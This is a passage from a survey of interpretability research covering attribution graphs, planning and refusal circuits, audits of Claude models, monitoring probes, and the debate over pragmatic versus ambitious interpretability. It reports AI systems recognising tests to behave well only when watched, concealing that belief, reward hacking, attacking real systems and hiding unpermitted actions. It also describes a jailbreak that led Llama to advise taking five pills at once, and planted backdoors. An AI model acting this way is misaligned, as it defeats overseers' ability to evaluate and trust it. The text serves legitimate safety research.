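The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they ran any perturbation tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

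In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They identified a group of California features using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging almost any important part of the network could make "Austin" less likely, but it would not normally produce the capital of the substituted state. Some substitutions needed much stronger changes, mainly when the new place was not a US state.

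This shows that the model can use the state to find the capital, but not how much of the original answer came from that route and how much from the shortcut.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Another prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write most of this line without any information about its ending and select a rhyme only at the last word, as a model that predicts one token at a time could do.

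The graph for "rabbit" contained important features at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These had positive edges to features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This changed the probability of the final word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

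In a further test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either the researchers counted leniently or the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. This may be because the transcoder lacks features for some words or because Haiku doesn't always plan, and the graphs can't show which.

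### Declining to answer

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The difference seems to depend on a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, and features for unfamiliar names add to the effect. Features for known people and known answers suppress it.

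Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

Not every prediction held. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

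The same account helps explain a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name even though it could not name one of his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

### What a selected case can show

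Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards what their tools can reveal.

A successful perturbation test is good evidence that a mechanism operates on the prompt tested. It doesn't show how common the mechanism is, because the researchers selected the case for its clear result. The estimate that the method succeeds on a quarter of prompts is rough, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which results were satisfying. The success rate could be much higher or lower on other kinds of prompts.

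A successful test also does not show that the account is complete. The researchers say they explain only a small fraction of what the model does, even in their best cases. The graph showed the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but other routes could run through parts of the model that the graph omits.

A mechanism is less likely to be a curiosity if it also appears in unrelated text. In the addition study, for example, one feature was active when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. The same feature is active in some academic citations, where the model seems to calculate the publication year by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

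### Planning in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They count something as planning only if a representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and leads the model to choose earlier words that fit. Predicting future output from the activations is not enough, since a model listing 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without any plan.

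The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". All five models usually produced "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always produced "a", and only the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

In the largest model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When models had failed, multiplying these features by five greatly improved the answers, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help.

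The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through other features, as the graph suggests. They could instead have promoted it directly, perhaps because the two often occur together, but the effect became much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed. None of these changes had much effect on the choice of "a", which the models tend to produce anyway.

In couplets, by contrast, features for the rhyme were active at the end of the first line, and replacing them with features for another rhyme changed how the second line ended. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 per cent.

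To test whether the model also chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the altered and original lines, then asked the altered model to complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each. The earlier words in the altered lines therefore led to the new rhyme no better than those in the originals, so there was little sign of the backward planning seen in Haiku. The largest models did sometimes plan a few words ahead, for instance with a feature for "night" active before the phrase "in the night".

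Some competent language models therefore don't plan the way Haiku does. But the two studies used different tests as well as different models, so they can't show at what model size this kind of planning begins.

### Models that read or generate images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gave Gemma 3 4B a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". The researchers then suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to ones related to Earth, much as the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

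Another graph suggests why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. The image encoder emphasises that the picture shows a hand, and the features for hands strongly activate "five". Visual features for "6" remain about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The model has features for counting objects in pictures, but the association between hands and "five" seems to outweigh them here.

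Human experts grouped the features in these graphs. The researchers ran their interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the results are more direct evidence about this replacement than about the original model. The researchers also acknowledge that, for sums shown in pictures, such as 1 + 2, it is hard to tell which features carry out the calculation and which only represent the result.

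The image generator FLUX.1[schnell] turns noise into a picture in four steps. Mazur and colleagues drew graphs for 20 image features at every step. On average, the part of the network that processes the prompt supplied 90 per cent of the attribution at the first step and 5 per cent at the last. If so, changing the prompt's features should affect the picture only early on. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

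This case is unusually strong because the shift went in the same direction for all 20 features and the intervention confirmed it. Earlier work had already shown that such models rely on the prompt mainly at the start, so the graphs recovered a known fact.

In a second case, a feature is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to features for cats. The researchers tried to turn dogs into cats, with 36 images for each intervention. Annotators judged the images blind, as in the colour experiment.

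| Change | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Suppress the dog features | 1 |
| Reverse the feature that inhibits cats | 0 |
| Do both | 13 |

Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 images but almost never produced a cat. The combination worked better, which supports the negative edges in the graph. But the researchers used weaker changes to both sets of features in the combined test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inhibiting feature. The combination also failed in almost two thirds of images.

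### Copying "Sally" and choosing "B"

Ameisen and colleagues published several prompts where tracing gave little insight. In one, Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it copied this word rather than another.

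The likely reason is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time. Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in much smaller models with the induction heads described earlier. The graph doesn't show the copying because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

The same problem is harder to work around when the mechanism is less familiar. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776 as answer A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. By searching manually, the researchers found three features that the graph had not pointed to. These were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they mattered.

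### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to add this missing information. Like HeadVis, the method splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. It starts from the formula

score = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q is the residual stream at the current token, x_k is the residual stream at the earlier token, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The researchers use sparse autoencoders to write each stream as a sum of learned features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

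a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j),

where a_i and a_j are the activations of the two features and v_i and v_j are their directions. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the last factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Together with the terms for constants and errors, the pairs add up to the whole score.

The method also has to identify which heads carried each edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use features of the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being traced.

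For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as a name that followed "Aunt". The researchers suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", but only in its effect on the relevant heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

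They had to do this in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they fixed the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the ones that stop attending.

For the question about the war, the attention heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving the "correct answer" features from B to A or C shifted the model's choice, which supports this part of the explanation. It is still unclear how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the information from the question.

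The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that these heads read changed the answer to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. The same heads seem to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

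In both versions of the banana question, the edges start from rather similar features on "banana", but different attention heads carry them, so a graph without heads would not show the difference.

Explaining a token's score does not fully explain how much attention it receives, however, because that also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 3 and the only other token a score of 1. The softmax then gives "Sally" 88 per cent of the attention. If the other token's score rises to 3, the share for "Sally" falls to 50 per cent, even though its own score and the pairs that produced it are unchanged. The method can calculate the pairs for every token, but a researcher still has to search them for the ones that lowered another token's score.

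The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also leaves out word order. If a text mentions several aunts, the heads need to attend to the right "Aunt" for each name. But some models add position information inside the attention layer, where the features do not represent it.

### When almost everything is an error

In another failed case, someone asks Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, with most of the request in scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refuses. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes.

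This is unsurprising, since the transcoder had seen little text of this kind during training, but it is a serious weakness because people who try to get round a model's safeguards often use unusual text. Arora and colleagues avoid transcoder errors by using the model's own neurons as nodes. For attention, Kamath and colleagues tried two other kinds of sparse model before choosing residual-stream features. In both, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

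Errors also vary within a single system. Mazur and colleagues found that, in the graphs of FLUX.1[schnell], features supplied 84 per cent of the input to text features but only 46 per cent of the input to image features. Error nodes, which also included parts of the graph the program had not had time to trace, supplied another 30 per cent of the input to image features.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

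A normal attribution graph includes only active features, so it can't explain a behaviour that depends on one feature keeping another inactive. Suppose the default input to a "can't answer" feature is 2 and a feature for Michael Jordan contributes −3. The total is −1, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. The graph may show why the model says "Basketball" without showing why it didn't decline to answer.

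Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by looking for features that were active on the Batkin prompt but inactive or weaker on the Jordan prompt, and then tracing what suppressed them. This comparison works well when a researcher already suspects what the missing feature does and can write a prompt that activates it. Relying on such a suspicion removes one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, their ability to reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for.

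Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more generally by switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active. In the example, switching off the Jordan feature would raise the total from −1 to 2 and reveal the "can't answer" feature. The search would miss a feature that either of two others can suppress alone, because switching off one would leave the other still suppressing it.

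## The record in audits, debugging and monitoring

Even a correct account of a network may not be worth the effort of producing it if a simpler tool does the same job. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the most useful interpretability tool was one of the simplest.

### A model that recognised its tests

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The result was therefore weak evidence of how Sonnet would behave outside the tests.

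Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition with a steering vector, which is added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), they gave the model one prompt that described a test and another that described a conversation with a real user, then subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. If the activations were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). Subtracting it from an activation of (2.5, 4) during a test would leave (0.5, 4). With the vector subtracted, Sonnet misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

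In one comparison on one model, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. Subtracting a vector can change behaviour through side effects, and Google DeepMind calls ruling these out a core difficulty of such work.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had reached a similar view of sparse autoencoders after studying them for most of 2024. The team predicted that a classifier built from a few learned features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Learned features also did poorly at unlearning (making a model forget something). They were more useful when researchers did not know what to look for, as when they helped uncover a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model.

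Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses, whereas steering vectors and linear probes are better for detecting or changing a concept that someone can already name. This is plausible because a researcher must already suspect, for example, that a model recognises tests before they can write the two prompts for a steering vector.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

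A model's own neurons might do some detection and steering without any extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons for each task, using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and estimates of what they contribute to the output. A chosen neuron's activation then served as a detector, and the fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream served as a steering vector.

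The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Neurons therefore seem most useful before anyone has labelled enough examples to train a good classifier, such as when a new kind of misuse appears. Someone still has to run the model on a large amount of text and describe the neurons before an agent can choose among them.

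Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, in models with three kinds of deliberately created fault:

- a backdoor, where a trigger in the prompt causes hidden behaviour
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
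- subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output although the text seems unrelated to it

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The fine-tuned model reused functions its neurons already had, so a description written for the original model could still help explain it.

This is a more realistic task than picking a planted trigger from a list, but the researchers still worked with faults created on purpose. The method also needs a clean earlier version of the model, which an auditor does not have if the fault arose during the original training.

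A second case study examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such models do worse on test questions about the subject, but a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. By looking inside the models, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. If the knowledge is still there, someone with access to the weights might be able to recover it.

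### Descriptions of activations and fast monitors

Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, used a method that turns activations into sentences. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation vector from the model under study, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the vector.

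During the audit, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also helped diagnose other behaviours relevant to safety. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the descriptions outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

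The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but each one covers a single activation vector and doesn't show which earlier units produced it. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent one could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

Monitoring a model in use also requires speed. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs of the Qwen-3 models each took at least a few seconds to produce. At five seconds per graph, tracing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 83 minutes, and someone would still have to read the graphs. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

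Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and trained the probes to detect it in real time. A probe can flag an answer without showing how the model came to cheat. An investigator might then use a graph to trace the flagged answers, since there would be only a few of them.

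### Tracing a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. *ADAG* used attribution graphs to study one that makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous medical advice. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice, says that five pills are left over from breakfast, and claims to be in a hurry. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once.

Earlier researchers had tried 150 variations of this prompt. The program traced graphs for all of them and sorted the neurons into 20 automatically labelled supernodes. The researchers then changed one supernode at a time on the original prompt and generated 50 answers for each change. With no supernode changed, 28 per cent of the answers were harmful.

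| Supernode's label | Neurons | Harmful answers when switched off | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The results for the first two supernodes support the graphs well. The first responds to "pills" and makes the model more cautious, while the second responds to "ridiculous" and weakens that caution. Across the 150 prompts, harmful answers were less common when the first had a high attribution and more common when the second did. However, some of the effect may come from damage to the model, because switching off the first supernode raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent.

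The last two labels would have misled anyone who relied on them. Judging by the labels, switching off "medication safety deflection" should make harmful advice more common and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should make it rarer, but the first eliminated harmful advice and the second doubled it. The labels may describe what these neurons respond to without describing their effect on this prompt. Something similar may explain the third row, since *ADAG* suggests that those neurons help the model follow instructions in general.

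Someone could probably discover that "ridiculous" matters without the graphs, by deleting it from the prompt. In the earlier study, rewording the prompt had already moved the rate of harmful answers between 0 and 88.5 per cent. The graphs also identify the particular neurons involved, which a developer could monitor or change. The experiment does not compare changing these neurons with using an ordinary steering vector, so it is unclear whether finding them was worth the extra work.

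### The cost of a graph and attempts to reduce it

Researchers can compute a steering vector from activations on as few as two prompts, but they need a trained transcoder before they can build a graph of learned features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,800 hours on one processor, or more than five months. Sharing the work among 64 processors could reduce this to about two and a half days, which is manageable for a large company. But a transcoder imitates one particular model, so a developer who releases new models every few months may have to keep training new transcoders.

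Reading the graphs is harder to speed up by buying hardware. Even after pruning, a reader may have hundreds of nodes to label, group and test. Mazur and colleagues built about 15 graphs for each of their experiments on an image generator.

Open libraries reduce the programming needed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released circuit-tracer in 2025 for finding circuits made of learned features. *CLT-Forge* also supports training transcoders. Users of either library still need to interpret the graph, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* and *ADAG* address this step.

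*ADAG* groups neurons by comparing how strongly each input token contributes to them and how they contribute to each possible output. Two neurons might have an input similarity of 0.9 because both respond to "Dallas", but an output similarity of −0.3 because one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Averaging these would give 0.3 and rate the neurons as somewhat similar. ADAG instead replaces negative similarities with zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), so this pair scores zero.

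This largely prevents opposing neurons from ending up in the same supernode, where the effects of changing them together would partly cancel out. With 16 supernodes on questions about state capitals, 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of supernodes.

The researchers also compared automatic descriptions with a human expert's for eight hand-picked supernodes in the Dallas graph. A language model tried to predict each supernode's inputs and effects from its description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

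| What the description covers | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Effects on the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The automatic descriptions did as well as the expert's on inputs and better on outputs. However, the program had an advantage because it wrote 20 candidates for each supernode and kept the highest-scoring one. The misleading labels in the jailbreak study show that a good average score does not make every label safe to act on.

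Automatic labelling can make graphs easier to read, but it does not explain error nodes or recover attention patterns that the method held fixed.

### Why two teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would concentrate on practical problems. The team wants its work to help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people) safe, and to be useful within about ten years, especially the next two to five.

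Google DeepMind gives two main reasons. Models now show behaviours worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks, and the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Sparse models still leave large, persistent errors. When researchers remove one component, others can compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models also now take many steps, use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which makes them harder to explain completely.

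The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a problem expected with future ones. One example is making Sonnet stop recognising when it is being tested. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and steering vectors, and try more complex ones only if these fail.

A proxy task can still mislead. A lie detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail against a model that plans its lies more carefully. But the team thinks its earlier measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, were worse guides because nobody knew how small the error had to be. The team would also judge ambitious research by practical results, but thinks such research should continue as one bet among several.

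Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has focused more on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research, but also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

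One reason for the change is that monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations could detect some of the reasoning that a model doesn't write out.

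Interpretability could also help investigate real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey says that explaining such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context influenced its decision. Attribution graphs could in principle help with the second question, since they trace an output back to the tokens that contributed to it. But an incident may involve thousands of tokens and many decisions, whereas most published graphs explain one token after a short prompt.

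Lindsey also wants to understand how training generalises, because attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### The case for a full account

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. It compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment provides a little information, and the programmer can hold a wrong belief for a long time, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. A full account of a model might distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it only pretends to be.

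The essay's other main argument is that developers who do not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working, and future models may be very different from current ones. For example, the success of the steering vector for Sonnet does not guarantee that the next model will represent tests in the same way.

Ambitious research also has ways to measure progress. For example, a strict test of a set of explanations would replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations and check whether the model still performs as well. The essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests its author can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests for now and aim to pass stricter ones over time.

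The essay compares two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLP layers. OpenAI's team has since trained models with few connections, in which about half a dozen channels and neurons explain tasks of similar complexity. To test these circuits, the team replaced everything outside them with averages over the full training data. This is stricter than averaging over the task's own prompts, because those averages can still carry information about the task.

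However, the team trained these models to be simple, so the comparison doesn't show that existing models contain such small circuits. Neurons and connections chosen at random from the sparse models are also much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. The essay proposes working up to a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and using the lessons to build a larger one.

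Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. If most neurons in ordinary models are already readable, researchers can study networks directly and use AI agents to run large-scale experiments, without first training a second model to untangle them. The number of neurons active on each token would still be a problem, though agents might be able to read far more of them than people can.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that full understanding of a large model is possible even in principle, because a person cannot hold all its details in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question does not solve this, since the person would also have to show that nothing else in the model changes the answer. The commenter still wants ambitious research to continue, partly because its results seem more likely to apply to very different future systems.

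A supporter of the essay argues that if developers use a practical monitor's output to train a model, they reward the model for hiding whatever the monitor detects. Training that avoids using the monitor directly can slow this down but may not prevent it. A deeper understanding of the model could let developers find and correct the cause of the bad behaviour instead. The argument depends on whether researchers can reach that understanding in time. The supporter estimates that promising research might need ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

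Some critics also object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can make AI substantially safer should generally prefer them.
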